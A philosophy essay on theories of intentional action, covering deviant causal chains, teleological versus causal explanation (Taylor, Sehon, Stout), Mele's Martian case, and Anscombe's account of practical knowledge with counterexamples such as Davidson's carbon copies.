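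Suppose, though, that the climber is staring at the rope and his right hand because he intends to let go, and then nervousness makes that hand open. His intention has directed his attention to the right place. Wu could reply that his attention did not connect what he saw with what his hand did. But Wu's condition, which Shepherd quotes, requires "appropriate" coupling between the two, and we may not be able to say what is appropriate without returning to the original problem.

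Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie distinguish intentions for the future, intentions to act now, and motor intentions, which deal with the fine details of a movement. They think deviance involves a failure at the level of motor intentions. That fits the climber, since no motor intention seems to direct his fingers. But even if someone formed a motor intention to open his hand, a trapped nerve could block it and cause a spasm that opened the hand anyway.

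Shepherd judges whether behaviour has a deviant cause by what normally happens across a range of circumstances similar to the agent's, including how anxious he is. His behaviour has a non-deviant cause if his plan is among its causes, if the behaviour matches the plan about as well as it normally would across that range, and if the causal route it took leads to that degree of match often enough. Shepherd's school basketball career ended when a flustered opponent, with his back to the basket, flipped the ball up and a strange spin carried it in. Shots produced in that way rarely go in, so this one was deviant.

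Nervousness rarely helps people do what they planned, but letting go of something may be an exception. A climber might have such bad nerves that his hand opens whenever he plans to drop someone. His nerves would produce the planned result nearly every time, yet he would never let go on purpose. Shepherd could include sticky ropes and safety latches in the range of circumstances, and the nervous climber would fail in those. This seems to be the right reply, but we then need to know which circumstances to include, and the obvious way to choose them is to ask what someone trying to let go could cope with.

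### Does "in the right way" mean "for the sake of the goal"?

George Wilson and Scott Sehon think the causalists' difficulties have a deeper source. Wilson, whom Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, quotes, saw in them "a global breakdown in the whole project of reduction". According to the review of Sehon's *Free Will and Action Explanation* (2016) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sehon argues both that the repairs fail and that the main attempts to reduce purposive explanation to causal explanation fail. The argument from deviance to the irreducibility of purpose goes roughly as follows:

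1. For a movement to be an action, the agent's mental states must cause it in the right way.
2. Every attempt to describe the right way either lets in a new deviant case or relies on a word like "guide", "control" or "appropriate".
3. When we ask what these words mean here, the answer is that the movement happens for the sake of the agent's goal.
4. So the causal theory uses the idea of purpose to explain what it is to act for a purpose.

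The second step relies on the failure of attempts so far, which would be stronger evidence if deviant causation were a problem only for theories of purpose. But McDonnell points out that causal theories of perception and knowledge have the same problem. Suppose a surgeon looks at a glass in front of a blindfolded patient and stimulates her brain to give her exactly the visual experience the glass would have given her. The glass has indirectly caused her experience, but she does not see it. A causal theory of seeing must therefore also require the object to cause the experience "in the right way", and there the phrase does not mean "for the sake of a goal".

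Sunburn has deviant cases too. If sunlight passing through a bottle sets fire to a shed, and the fire burns a man, the sun has caused his burn, but he does not have sunburn. The sun causes sunburn in the right way when its ultraviolet light damages the skin. People could recognise sunburn long before anyone could explain how the sun causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman took a similar view of action and thought that finding the right causal route was a task for science, not philosophy.

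This comparison is limited because sunburn typically comes about in one way, whereas intentions may guide movements in many, as the prosthesis suggests. If these ways had nothing in common except being ways of pursuing a goal, Sehon would be right that we could not define action in purely causal terms.

The third step is doubtful too. Just as we can describe a thermostat without mentioning goals, a causalist can say that signals from the woman's hand differ from what her intention represents, and that this difference changes how her muscles contract. This assumes that her intention represents something. If Tugby is right that representation itself involves purpose, the causal theory may be circular after all. But the circularity would then come from the idea of an intention, and the climber example would not be what shows it.

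Barry also distinguishes the claim that purposive explanations are causal from the claim that we can reduce purpose to something else. Wilson and Sehon tend to conflate the two. If we can't complete the definition, that is a problem only for the claim about reduction. Davidson accepted that reasons cause actions but did not expect a reduction. He argued that if we could list every condition that an intentional action requires, we would have a law that whenever those conditions hold, the person acts, and the law would not need to mention causes. He wrote that "unavoidable mention of causality is a cloak for ignorance", and did not believe that anyone would find a strict law of this kind.

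Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, thinks that giving up reduction is not enough to avoid the problem, because deviance affects any theory that uses a causal connection to define or explain action. But a woman's desire for a drink can explain why she reaches for one even if nobody can state in general how desires must cause actions, just as a tremor can explain why a glass fell even if we don't know the law connecting the two events.

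### Deviance without causes

Barry argues that theories which reject mental causes have deviant cases of their own. Wilson and Carl Ginet both hold, roughly, that a person acted in order to achieve something if she intended that very action to achieve it, whether or not the intention caused anything. Barry imagines Andy, a terrible basketball player who throws the ball wildly, intending by that throw to score. The ball veers to the right, and an onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch. This turns on a fan that blows the ball into the hoop, but Andy has not scored intentionally.

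This is less damaging than Barry suggests, because Ginet's condition implies only that Andy threw the ball in order to score, which he did. Like the case of the gunman and the pigs, Andy's case shows that someone who rejects mental causes must also say what makes a success intentional, but it does not show that their account of purpose is false.

A variation on the climber example tests Ginet's condition better. As nervousness makes the climber's hand open, he notices and intends that very movement to rid him of the weight, but the intention comes too late to affect the movement. The right sort of intention now accompanies the movement, yet he is still not letting go in order to be rid of the weight. Ginet can reply that his condition applies only to actions, and that the opening of this hand is not an action. But then he is relying on the distinction between actions and mere movements that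 the causal theory was trying to explain.

*Reasons and Action Explanation* concludes more generally that the problem of how agents are guided by their reasons threatens every theory of action. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, called the dispute a stalemate, because causalists have no causal account of deviance and their opponents have difficulty with what would have happened in other circumstances. Causalists seem slightly better placed, however, because they can at least point out that the climber's hand would have opened in the same way on a stickier rope. An opponent who says only that the hand did not open in order to get rid of the weight is right, but has just restated what we were trying to explain.

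## Can a purpose explain an action without being a cause of it?

We can say that the climber's hand did not open in order to get rid of the weight without having a theory of purpose. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor had offered such a theory in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), where he asked what form the laws of behaviour would take if animals and people really acted for the sake of goals.

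### Laws that mention a goal

A law of mechanics relates a thing's motion to its present state and the forces on it. Under a teleological law, as Taylor understood it, a thing does B whenever the state of the thing and its surroundings makes B necessary for reaching goal G. A hungry leopard, for example, stalks an antelope when it needs to stalk to get a meal. If the antelope were lame, something else would be enough, and the leopard would do that.

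A leopard can stalk an antelope in order to eat it without anything in the future acting on the leopard. In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett describes the relevant fact as a property the animal already has. It is placed and built so that if it soon does some action A, it will reach some goal G shortly afterwards. A leopard can have this property and never eat the antelope, for example, if a hunter frightens it off before it starts to stalk.

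Taylor contrasted teleological laws with Newton's principle of inertia, which doesn't single out any direction as the one in which bodies naturally move. A comet therefore has no destination that it would reach if nothing interfered. But if teleological laws govern the woman in her kitchen, we can explain why she reached for the glass and drank just by saying that drinking was her goal. If she reaches for it and doesn't drink, we look for something that got in the way.

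A homing torpedo also fits a law of this form, since it turns left when it must do so to hit the ship. But an engineer can derive that law from facts about the torpedo's sensors and rudder, without mentioning targets. Taylor wanted to know whether the teleological laws of human behaviour are basic or also follow from laws stated without reference to goals, and he thought this was an empirical question. He argued that behaviourist psychologists, who hoped to explain behaviour as responses to stimuli, had failed to account for what is distinctive in human behaviour. But he concluded that the evidence did not yet show whether explanation by purpose was basic.

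Taylor thought that purpose, as he defined it, was incompatible with a causal explanation of the same behaviour, and Norman Malcolm soon argued for something similar. If they were right, a neuroscientist could discover that nobody has ever reached for a glass in order to drink. Sher (1975), in *Charles Taylor on purpose and causation*, replied that all actions might still have causes even if Taylor's definition were correct. He also thought the definition missed at least one aspect of our idea of purpose.

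Sher seems to be right about causes. The torpedo turns because it has to turn to hit the ship, and also because an electric current moves its rudder. An engineer who derives the first fact from the wiring explains why it is true rather than disproving it. Taylor could answer that the torpedo has no purpose of its own precisely because the first fact can be derived this way. But there are other possible explanations, such as that its builders gave it its target and that it needs nothing.

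### Neural states without a pattern

Denis Noble raised a different difficulty in 1967, which he recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (2022). Taylor's view seemed to him to require that a person's behaviour could differ without any corresponding difference in the nervous system. As a physiologist, he found that hard to accept.

Taylor replied that there need be no gap. Suppose we record a series of behavioural states, B1, B2 and B3, and the corresponding neural states, E1, E2 and E3. Every B may have its E, yet only the Bs may form a pattern that explains anything. On Monday the woman picks up a glass, on Tuesday she turns on the tap, and on Wednesday she asks a guest to pass the jug. The nerves and muscles involved may have little in common, but each time she does what it takes to get a drink.

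Noble answered that this made the dispute conceptual. If both sides expect the same recordings, they cannot use recordings to determine which series explains the behaviour.

Taylor seems to be mostly right. Researchers could test whether the neural states are as disordered as he supposed, and a simple neural pattern common to every attempt to get a drink would weaken his reply. But even if there is no such pattern, each neural state may still cause the next in a lawful way. The states would be disordered only as an explanation of what she was trying to do.

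Biologists face the same choice of question. Noble's teacher J. Z. Young discovered the squid's giant nerve fibre, which helps the animal escape predators by jet propulsion. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the mathematics of the impulse that travels along it, and won a Nobel Prize. Young reportedly said the prize was like honouring the typewriter instead of the author. The impulse helps cause the escape, even though escaping does not appear in the equations.

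### The goal that makes most sense

Later critics of causalism stopped looking for teleological laws. George Wilson, G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon hold that we can't reduce explanation by purpose to explanation by causes. According to Capraru, Wilson suggested that reasons might well cause actions, and mainly denied that this is what we mean when we give someone's reason. But Sehon denies that reasons cause actions at all. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, credits Schueler with the point that even the causalist's phrase "in the right way" expresses a standard, and standards have no place in a scientific account of causes.

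Sehon gives the most detailed account of how we identify a purpose. On his view, we start with a working theory of the person's beliefs, desires and circumstances. We then look for the goal that would make the person most rational, meaning one that the behaviour was a good way to reach and that was worth reaching from the person's point of view.

In Löhrer's example, Sally presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper just before she has to submit it. Pressing the key was an excellent way to delete the file. But she cared about the paper and isn't impulsive, so saying that she pressed the key in order to delete the paper would force us to revise much of what we know about her. It makes more sense to suppose that she was trying to save the file and made a mistake.

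This method excludes earthquakes. A slip is a good way to reduce the strain in a rock, but nothing about the rock suggests that low strain is worth anything to it. According to Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon also excludes heat-seeking missiles, plants and wasps, because we can explain what they do without crediting them with values. He includes cats, because being fed or let outside seems to be worth something to them. So Sehon sets a much higher standard for having a goal than the cyberneticists did.

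Sehon's standard also makes action a matter of degree, since the less sense behaviour makes in light of the agent's plans and goals, the less it is an action. Suppose a man takes a fourth slice of cake although he thinks he ought to stop. He seems to be acting just as fully as when he took the first slice, only less wisely. Sehon accepts and defends this implication, but it is hard to believe.

People do not always act on their most respectable reason. Löhrer quotes an example from Alfred Mele in which Al mows his lawn one morning. The time suits his schedule, but he also wants revenge on a neighbour whose mower woke him at dawn. Acting for convenience would make him look more reasonable, but he may have done it for revenge. Sehon could reply that we should also consider what Al would have done if his neighbour had been away.

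### Why Mary ate the asparagus

Davidson asked what makes one of several available reasons the reason for an action. Löhrer and Sehon answer this challenge by appealing to what the person would have done if circumstances had been different. In their example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary could eat asparagus because it is delicious or because it is healthy. If she would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, then she ate it for her health.

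A causalist can agree with all of this. If Mary's desire to be healthy caused her to eat the asparagus, we would expect the same things to be true of her. The disagreement is about what makes them true. Sehon thinks a basic fact about purpose does, namely that Mary directed her eating towards being healthy. Löhrer sees a stalemate too, because neither side can appeal to its own kind of fact without assuming what the other denies. He adds that causalists have no better way of finding Mary's reason. They can't watch a desire produce a movement, so they also have to ask which explanation makes the best sense of her.

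The review of Sehon's 2016 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a problem about Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Suppose he would have turned it up even if his wife had been out shopping. This suggests that he wanted to scare the cat, but it doesn't settle the question, because he may have done it to annoy his wife and would have tried to scare the cat only if she had been out.

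Asking what Joe would have done in other situations would help identify his purpose. For example, would he have turned the song off if his wife had said she loved it? But if his purpose is what makes the answer true, as Sehon holds, the answer is only evidence of his purpose and doesn't tell us what having that purpose consists in. Causalists have trouble with backup reasons too, but they can at least say that they are looking for whichever desire actually led Joe to turn the knob.

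Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, tries to meet the challenge in another way. We often explain what people are doing by mentioning something larger that they are doing, as when we say that someone is cracking eggs because she is making omelettes. For Fritts, the larger activity is a premise in practical reasoning whose conclusion is the cracking of the eggs itself, and a reason explains an action by belonging to the same structure. On this view, Larry went to Gus's because he was getting a haircut, and he was not engaged in buying a soda at all. But the two errands would have begun with the same steps, so we still need to know what made it true, as he left the house, that he was on one and not the other.

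Even if Wilson and Sehon can meet Davidson's challenge, they still face Capraru's question of why people so often do what they have reason to do. Wilson held that it is a fundamental fact about agents that they won't even try to do something unless they think it might promote some objective. Every theory has to leave something unexplained, but a causalist can hope to leave only laws that also cover storms and falling glasses, while Wilson needs a fundamental fact that concerns only agents. In a passage that Stoutland quotes, Sehon admits that a theory which derived his principles from physical science would be better, other things being equal, than one that left them as "brute, irreducible facts".

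### Norm and the Martians

Mele devised a case in which a man's movements fit his purposes perfectly, although he does not seem to be acting. Norm intends to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse him, and send jolts to his muscles that take him up the ladder just as he planned. If they detect any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give him back control. The climb makes excellent sense given Norm's goals, so Sehon's theory implies that it is an action, but Mele thinks Norm isn't doing anything.

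Sehon replies that Norm is acting, because we would hold him fully responsible if he had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had squeezed his finger for him. The reviewer answers that we would do so only if we already thought the squeezing was Norm's action. We might also blame Norm just for deciding to kill and sticking to his decision, both of which he did without the Martians' help.

Sehon also compares Norm with Jane, who has a paralysed finger. Doctors install a device in her brain that detects when she is about to move the finger, and a computer then makes it move exactly as she planned. Sehon thinks Jane moves the finger. The reviewer doubts this and imagines Jaya, whose nerves can't carry out any of her intentions, so a computer raises her hand whenever she intends to raise it. The reviewer thinks the computer raises the hand, not Jaya. But it seems more natural to say that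 Jaya raises her hand through the computer, as other people raise theirs through their nerves.

So Sehon is probably right about Jane, but her case does not settle Norm's. Jane's device is like the reliable prosthesis. The Martians chose to carry out this plan on this occasion, so they are more like Peacocke's neurophysiologist.

In one variation, the Martians move Norm up the ladder before he has thought of climbing it. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting here. He argues that Norm would be baffled to find his legs taking him up a ladder, and that his bafflement would make no sense if he were climbing for a purpose. The reviewer objects that people can be baffled by their own purposive behaviour too. Someone lost in thought may be amazed to end up by the stove, although the smell of fresh cookies explains why she went there.

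In the other variation, Norm wants both to climb the ladder and to clean the garage, and the Martians take him up the ladder before he has decided which to do. Sehon seems committed to saying that Norm is acting, because his movements fit a desire he has. But it is hard to see how merely adding a desire could turn something that happens to Norm into something he does.

This variation seems the most damaging. If the Martians had tossed a coin and made Norm clean the garage, that would have fitted his desires just as well. Sehon could say that the movement isn't Norm's because, if Norm had needed another route to his hat, he would have taken it only if the Martians had happened to move him that way. But that is a fact about what controls Norm's legs, and control looks like a causal relation. So a purpose seems to explain a movement only if the agent's having that purpose makes some causal difference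 to the movement, whatever else the explanation involves.

### Thermostats, helmsmen and light switches

In a 1984 article, Arthur Collins made control central to purpose, but he thought that we explain an action by its outcome and not by an earlier desire for that outcome. He accepted that people usually have such desires and that these may help produce their actions.

Grigore's three-step argument in *Explaining Actions* (2022) begins with systems that keep something constant, such as a body that keeps its temperature steady in changing weather. A helmsman does much the same when he turns the wheel to hold a course against shifting winds and currents. The disturbances vary, but the outcome stays the same because something compensates for them.

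Collins finally extended the account to ordinary actions such as turning on a light, where there is no obvious disturbance. He suggested that the person compensates for the fact that the light won't come on without help. More plausibly, he argued that when we give someone's reason for an action, we imply that the person would have done something else if the action had failed. If the bulb were dead, for example, the person would change it or light a candle.

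Grigore objects that an outcome can be constant by coincidence. A mathematical function may have the value 3 whatever number we put into it, but it isn't compensating for anything. Likewise, a heavy jar may stay on its shelf through a dozen small tremors without compensating for them. Grigore concludes that Collins needs a clearer account of compensation, one that distinguishes compensatory actions from random events and mere effects.

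That account must include the claim that the correction happens because of the disturbance. Collins required this of bodies but left it open for the helmsman, because he was unsure how action and causation are related. Leaving it open seems to be a mistake. If the helmsman's turns of the wheel had no causal connection with shifts in the wind, the boat would stay on course only by luck, and he would not be steering it. So an explanation by outcome can depend on causes that it doesn't mention, though this does not show that a desire caused him to turn the wheel.

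### Irreducible but still causal

Stoutland agrees with Sehon that we can't reduce explanations of action to physical science, but thinks many of them are causal anyway. Sehon assumes that a causal explanation must rest on a law of the kind physicists look for. Stoutland follows Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an effect is something that derives from its cause, and that a cause can be enough to produce an effect on one occasion without making it inevitable.

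In Stoutland's example, Klaus gives money to a beggar because, as he sees it, she is poor. She may in fact be rich, and Klaus might walk past her tomorrow in exactly the same circumstances. But his giving arose from her poverty as he saw it, and without that he would have kept his money. Stoutland thinks this is enough for a causal explanation.

Stoutland also argues that Sehon relies on causal ideas without admitting it. Sehon says that if Joan had not had the goal of getting some wine, she would not have gone to the kitchen. Stoutland takes this to be a claim about what produced her going. Sehon could reply that not all dependence is causal. If a woman hadn't opened her fingers, she wouldn't have opened her hand, but opening her fingers didn't cause her to open her hand. But Joan's case is different, because she had the goal before she moved and could have had it without moving. Her going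 seems to depend on the goal much as the glass's fall depends on the tremor.

Stoutland's other complaint is that Sehon sees goals where there are none. If a friend waves from across the street and you wave back, you are responding to something that has already happened, not trying to bring anything about. Describing your movement as a wave involves purpose, since you meant it as one, but you waved because your friend waved first. If you waved to get a taxi, the explanation would involve a goal too.

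Sehon might say that you waved in order to return the greeting. But in these circumstances waving *is* returning the greeting, so the return is not a further result of the wave. Stoutland therefore seems to be right that people do some things on purpose without doing them as a means to anything. If he is, the woman differs from the earthquake both in pursuing goals and in responding to reasons.

Rowland Stout goes further than Stoutland. In *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991), he argues that explanations by purpose are causal. On his view, if we ask what made something happen and a purpose satisfies us as an answer, we have learned a cause. He thinks philosophers who deny this have reached "a certain level of desperation".

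For Stout, the cause is a process that adapts its results to what it is rational to do. Suppose Boris returns a jacket because he can't afford it. Most philosophers would say the more immediate explanation is that Boris *thought* he couldn't afford it. Stout believes this gets the order wrong, since we can credit Boris with thoughts and intentions only because we can already see his behaviour as adapting to his situation. Stout's view is close to Charles Taylor's idea that behaviour occurs because it is what a goal requires, but Stout sees no conflict between that idea and causation.

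Mistakes are a problem for Stout, as they were for the view that reasons are facts. If Boris misread the price and could easily have afforded the jacket, Stout could say that a process that usually adapts to the facts has gone wrong, but to explain what Boris did, we would still have to know what he thought.

### Running for the last bus

Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, argues that Stout and Davidson are describing different actions. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any kind. Either fact would justify buying them, so which was Ashwin's reason? Davidson and others whom Butterfill calls Mentalists say it depends on Ashwin's state of mind, such as which belief he acted on. Teleologists say it depends on how the action works. For Millikan, the relevant fact is the one that explains why earlier actions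 of this type succeeded. For Stout, it is the one that must be true for buying lilies to be a suitable way of cheering Sarah up.

The two groups might give the same reasons in every case, so we can't decide between them by finding a case where their reasons differ. Millikan, for example, can define what Ashwin believes by the conditions under which acting on the belief succeeds. Butterfill instead argues that neither account fits everything people do.

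Some actions happen because they are reasonable, although the agent is not aware of any reasons for them. Someone who saw the last bus about to leave and ran might have been trying to reach it in time, or hoping the driver would see her and wait. There may be a fact about which it was, but she was probably aware only of dismay. Butterfill thinks that infants, dogs and rats also act intelligently without reflecting on reasons. Other actions happen partly because the agent is aware of her reasons and thinks they are good.

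A single action may even seem to change from one kind to the other. Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom in order to console him. At first she has no idea why a kiss would console him, but then she works it out and carries on kissing him. Butterfill says Ayesha now acts partly because she finds what she is doing reasonable.

This seems to be a real difference. If Ayesha had worked out that the kiss would only upset Tom, she could have stopped for that reason, which a rat could not do. But she was trying to console Tom all along, so this may be one action that she comes to control in a further way rather than two kinds of action. The runner's ignorance is also limited. She may be unable to say which consideration moved her, but she can say, without watching her legs, that she is running for the bus.

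## Does knowing what one is doing make it an intentional action?

The woman running for the bus can say what she is doing without looking, while an onlooker has to watch her to find out. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, made this kind of knowledge central to action. For her, what matters is how the agent understands what she is doing. She denied that we mention some extra feature accompanying an action when we call it intentional.

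### A special sense of "Why?"

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. She saw that this might be circular, because "reason for acting" is no clearer than "intentional action". So she tried to describe which answers give a reason and which reject the question.

In one of Anscombe's examples, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, someone knocks a cup off a table. Asked why, he says he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He knows what made him jump without having to investigate, but he has not given a reason for knocking the cup over. Reasons can come before an action just as causes can, so timing doesn't explain the difference. Someone who explains a killing by saying "He killed my father" gives a reason, although the father died first. Anscombe thought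 that revenge, unlike a startle, involves ideas of good and harm.

People can also reject the question by saying they were not aware of doing the thing. A man sawing a plank may not know that the plank belongs to Smith or that his saw is squeaking. He is sawing intentionally, but he isn't intentionally sawing Smith's plank, even though these are the same action. But someone who answers that they are doing it for no particular reason accepts the question, so a woman who idly turns her glass round on the table can be doing that intentionally.

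### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison, whose effects nobody notices until it is too late. The people in the house control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner thinks that good men will come to power if these people die, and he has told the man at the pump all this.

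If we keep asking the man why, his answers give us a series of descriptions of what he is doing:

1. He is moving his arm up and down.
2. He is operating the pump.
3. He is replenishing the water supply.
4. He is poisoning the inhabitants.

He does each of these things in order to do the next. Anscombe held that he is performing one action, which is intentional under all four descriptions, and that the last description gives the intention with which he does the rest. He may add that he wants good men in power. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out, such an answer goes beyond anything happening now, so it states only a further intention.

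The man's pump also clicks out a rhythm, and his arm casts a face-like shadow on a rockery. These effects don't belong in the series, because he isn't moving his arm to produce them.

An earthquake can also produce a series of events, as when a tremor shakes a table, the table tips a glass, and the crash wakes a cat. Each event causes the next, but none happens in order to bring about another. Schwenkler, in *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”*, draws this contrast using a woman called Vashti, who moves her hand to crack an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. When we say that she is moving her hand because she is making a soufflé, we mean that the movement is a means to making the soufflé, not that making the soufflé caused the movement in the way that the blow of an axe causes a tree to fall.

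Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he doesn't care about it and is only doing his usual job. Anscombe thought this answer does not make the poisoning intentional. But she did not think people's intentions are whatever they say they are. If the man had gone out of his way to keep the poison in the water, we would have good reason not to believe him.

### The cause of what it understands

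Anscombe used the term "practical knowledge" for the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions. They have it "without observation", much as they know the position of their limbs. I can say what I am writing on a blackboard without reading it, but anyone else has to look.

This tells us only how we don't get such knowledge. Schwenkler thinks that Anscombe's readers have paid too much attention to this point and too little to a phrase she took from Thomas Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Ordinary knowledge, by contrast, comes from the thing known, as when a seismologist knows that there was an earthquake because there was one.

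This cause is at least a formal cause, like the arrangement that makes bricks and timber a house. On this reading, Vashti's understanding of what she is doing makes her movements parts of one action. A film of her hand striking the egg against the bowl could fail to show whether she was making a soufflé or checking whether the egg was rotten, but her understanding determines which she was doing. Philosophers disagree about whether Anscombe thought practical knowledge also produces the movements, as a builder produces a house.

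Anscombe explained the difference between the two kinds of knowledge with a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose butter is on the shopper's list, but he has put margarine in his basket. If the detective has written "butter", he should correct his record. The shopper should change what is in the basket, because in his case "the mistake is in the performance".

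A seismologist is always in the detective's position. If her report disagrees with the earthquake, the report is wrong, and what anyone thinks of the earthquake doesn't change what it was. Feedback and natural selection did not seem to explain where the woman who picks up vinegar gets her own standard of success. Anscombe can therefore say that it comes from her understanding of what she is doing, which is drinking water.

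However, this does not show that the standard has to be *knowledge*. The woman isn't drinking water, so she can't know that she is. She does have an intention, and a causalist can say that intentions set the standard. Anscombe raised a similar problem herself. A man might direct a building project without seeing it, and know what is going up because he gave the orders. But if nobody carries out his orders, it is hard to see how he can know this.

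A thought can also bring about what it represents without the result being an intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trips partly because she thinks she will. Her thought helps to make itself true, but she doesn't trip on purpose. Schwenkler answers that practical knowledge aims at producing something and guides the agent in producing it. That seems right, but it means a formal cause is not enough on its own. We also need to know how the agent's thought controls her movements, which is what causalists were trying to explain.

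### Unfinished actions

One reason to think that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing is that people who say "I didn't realise I was doing that" were not doing it intentionally. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they usually mean they had no idea they were doing it, which is a stronger claim than that they lacked knowledge.

Michael Thompson, who divided the pushing of a stone into smaller pushes, and others have a better argument. It starts from actions that are still going on:

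1. If a process is under way and later reaches its end, this is no accident. It is no accident that a burning house later burns down.
2. In an intentional action, the agent's representation of what she is doing connects the process with its end.
3. So if she is doing something intentionally, her representation of doing it is true, and not by accident.
4. A representation that is true, and not by accident, is knowledge.

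Suppose a woman writing a letter stops to cook a snack. In a broad sense she is still writing the letter, although nothing she does at the stove helps get it written. Her idea of what she is doing connects what she wrote before the snack with what she writes afterwards. A series of earthquakes may also have quiet periods, but its shocks are connected by stress in the rock.

Thompson also points out that we usually explain actions while they are unfinished. "I am moving the lever because I am pumping water" sounds natural, but "I have moved the lever because I have pumped water" sounds as if the speaker had promised to move the lever once the pumping was done. This is a fair criticism of theories that consider only completed actions, such as flipping a switch. But a causalist can accept it by saying that an intention guides an action for as long as the action lasts.

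The fourth step is the weakest. A true belief can be well connected to the facts in one way and still not be knowledge, because the person could easily have been wrong.

### Ten carbon copies

Davidson gave the standard counterexample. A man presses hard as he writes on a stack of carbon paper, intending to make ten legible copies. He doesn't know whether the impression is reaching the bottom sheet, and has no confidence that it is. Davidson thought that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

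Philosophers long regarded this case as decisive. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley 2022) describes a reply by Thompson and Will Small, who distinguish two versions of it. In the first, the man can check the stack and write again on any sheets that are still blank. He knows that he is making ten copies even if his first attempt produces only six, because he hasn't finished. In the second, he has only one attempt. Thompson and Small agree that this man doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but they say that if he succeeds, it is by luck, like winning a lottery.

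This seems right about the first version, but Kirley argues that the reply to the second rests on confusing luck with surprise. Suppose you pick a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up. Winning would be no surprise, but you wouldn't have won intentionally. A dancer who has mastered a difficult move may be so nervous on stage that she expects to get it wrong, but if she gets it right, she does so intentionally. The man with one attempt is more like the dancer, since his success would show an ability he could use again.

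Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, give the example of the baseball player Albert Pujols, who in 2003 got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official turns at bat, compared with about 26 per cent for the average player. His hits came from years of practice and great control over his swing, so he seems to have got many of them intentionally. But he failed nearly two times in three, so he did not know, as he swung, that he was getting a hit. An Anscombean could say that Pujols only tries intentionally, but then the same would be true of someone who often spills egg down the side of the bowl and this time cracks one cleanly, as she meant to.

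Schwenkler had already come up with a case that doesn't depend on a difficult skill. A man is filling one of several cisterns to poison a household. He knows that some of the cisterns are broken, but not which ones. His happens to be intact. He is filling it intentionally, although he can say only that he *thinks* he is filling it. This seems a clear case of intentional action without knowledge. Schwenkler believes that such cases are unusual, while Shepherd and Carter think they are common in everyday life.

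Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, discusses an objection he considers even more powerful. While someone is acting, there is not yet a fact about whether he will succeed, so he can't know that he will. Thompson's point about unfinished actions helps here, since a woman can know that she is crossing the road even if a car is about to make her turn back. But *Knowing What I Have Done* argues that knowing what one is doing must include knowing what one has done so far. That also seems right, and it makes observation harder to do without. A man who has no idea whether any water has reached the cistern hardly knows that he is filling it, and he may have to look to find out.

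### Weaker conditions

Davidson still thought that agents must know what they are doing under at least one description under which it is intentional. The man with the carbon paper, for example, knows that he is writing. Kieran Setiya and David Velleman require belief instead of knowledge, but this doesn't obviously help, since the man has no confident belief that he is making ten copies. Others say only that agents *normally* know what they are doing. That is probably true, but it wouldn't explain what makes an action intentional, just as the fact that swans are normally white doesn't explain what makes a bird a swan.

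Davidson's condition is the most plausible of these, since it is hard to imagine someone acting on purpose with no idea of anything she is doing. But this knowledge might result from acting intentionally. Sarah Paul argues that we know what we intend and infer from it, quickly and unconsciously, what we are doing. Critics reply that we would then know our own actions only as an observer might. But if Paul is right, the man at the pump knows what he is doing because he is doing it intentionally, and this knowledge is not what makes his action intentional.

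In *What we know when we act*, Kearl (2023) tries to combine Anscombe's approach with causalism by appealing to a different kind of knowledge, knowing how to do something. To turn right on a bicycle, you typically start by steering left, though most cyclists don't realise they do this. Kearl's cyclist, Billy, says that you start by steering right, then gets on his bicycle, steers left and turns right. For Kearl, Billy turns intentionally because he knows how to, even though he can't correctly explain how. Al, who has never played darts, intends to hit the bullseye and does so with his first throw, but he doesn't hit it intentionally because he didn't know how to.

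Kearl calls what Billy has "ability-constituting knowledge", and thinks it can help causalists deal with deviant causal chains. On this view, an intention causes a movement in the right way only if the agent's know-how also causes the movement, or is what makes the intention cause the movement. The climber's case doesn't meet this condition, because his hand opened as a result of his nerves rather than his know-how.

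This describes well what went wrong, but it does not seem to complete the causal theory. The climber knows how to let go of a rope, so Kearl must require that an agent use his know-how in the movement, not merely have it. Explaining what that involves may be as hard as explaining "in the right way". Billy's case does not show that know-how can replace the knowledge Anscombe had in mind either, because although he is wrong about how he turns, he knows that he is turning right and why.

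### The standpoint of the person deciding

Causalists usually approach action as a scientist might, by asking what an observer would identify as the causes of a movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Thomas Nagel, Christine Korsgaard and Akeel Bilgrami are among those who draw on Immanuel Kant and hold that we should study action from the agent's own perspective. On a strong version of this view, action can be recognised only from that perspective, and an observer who leaves it out finds only movements and their causes.

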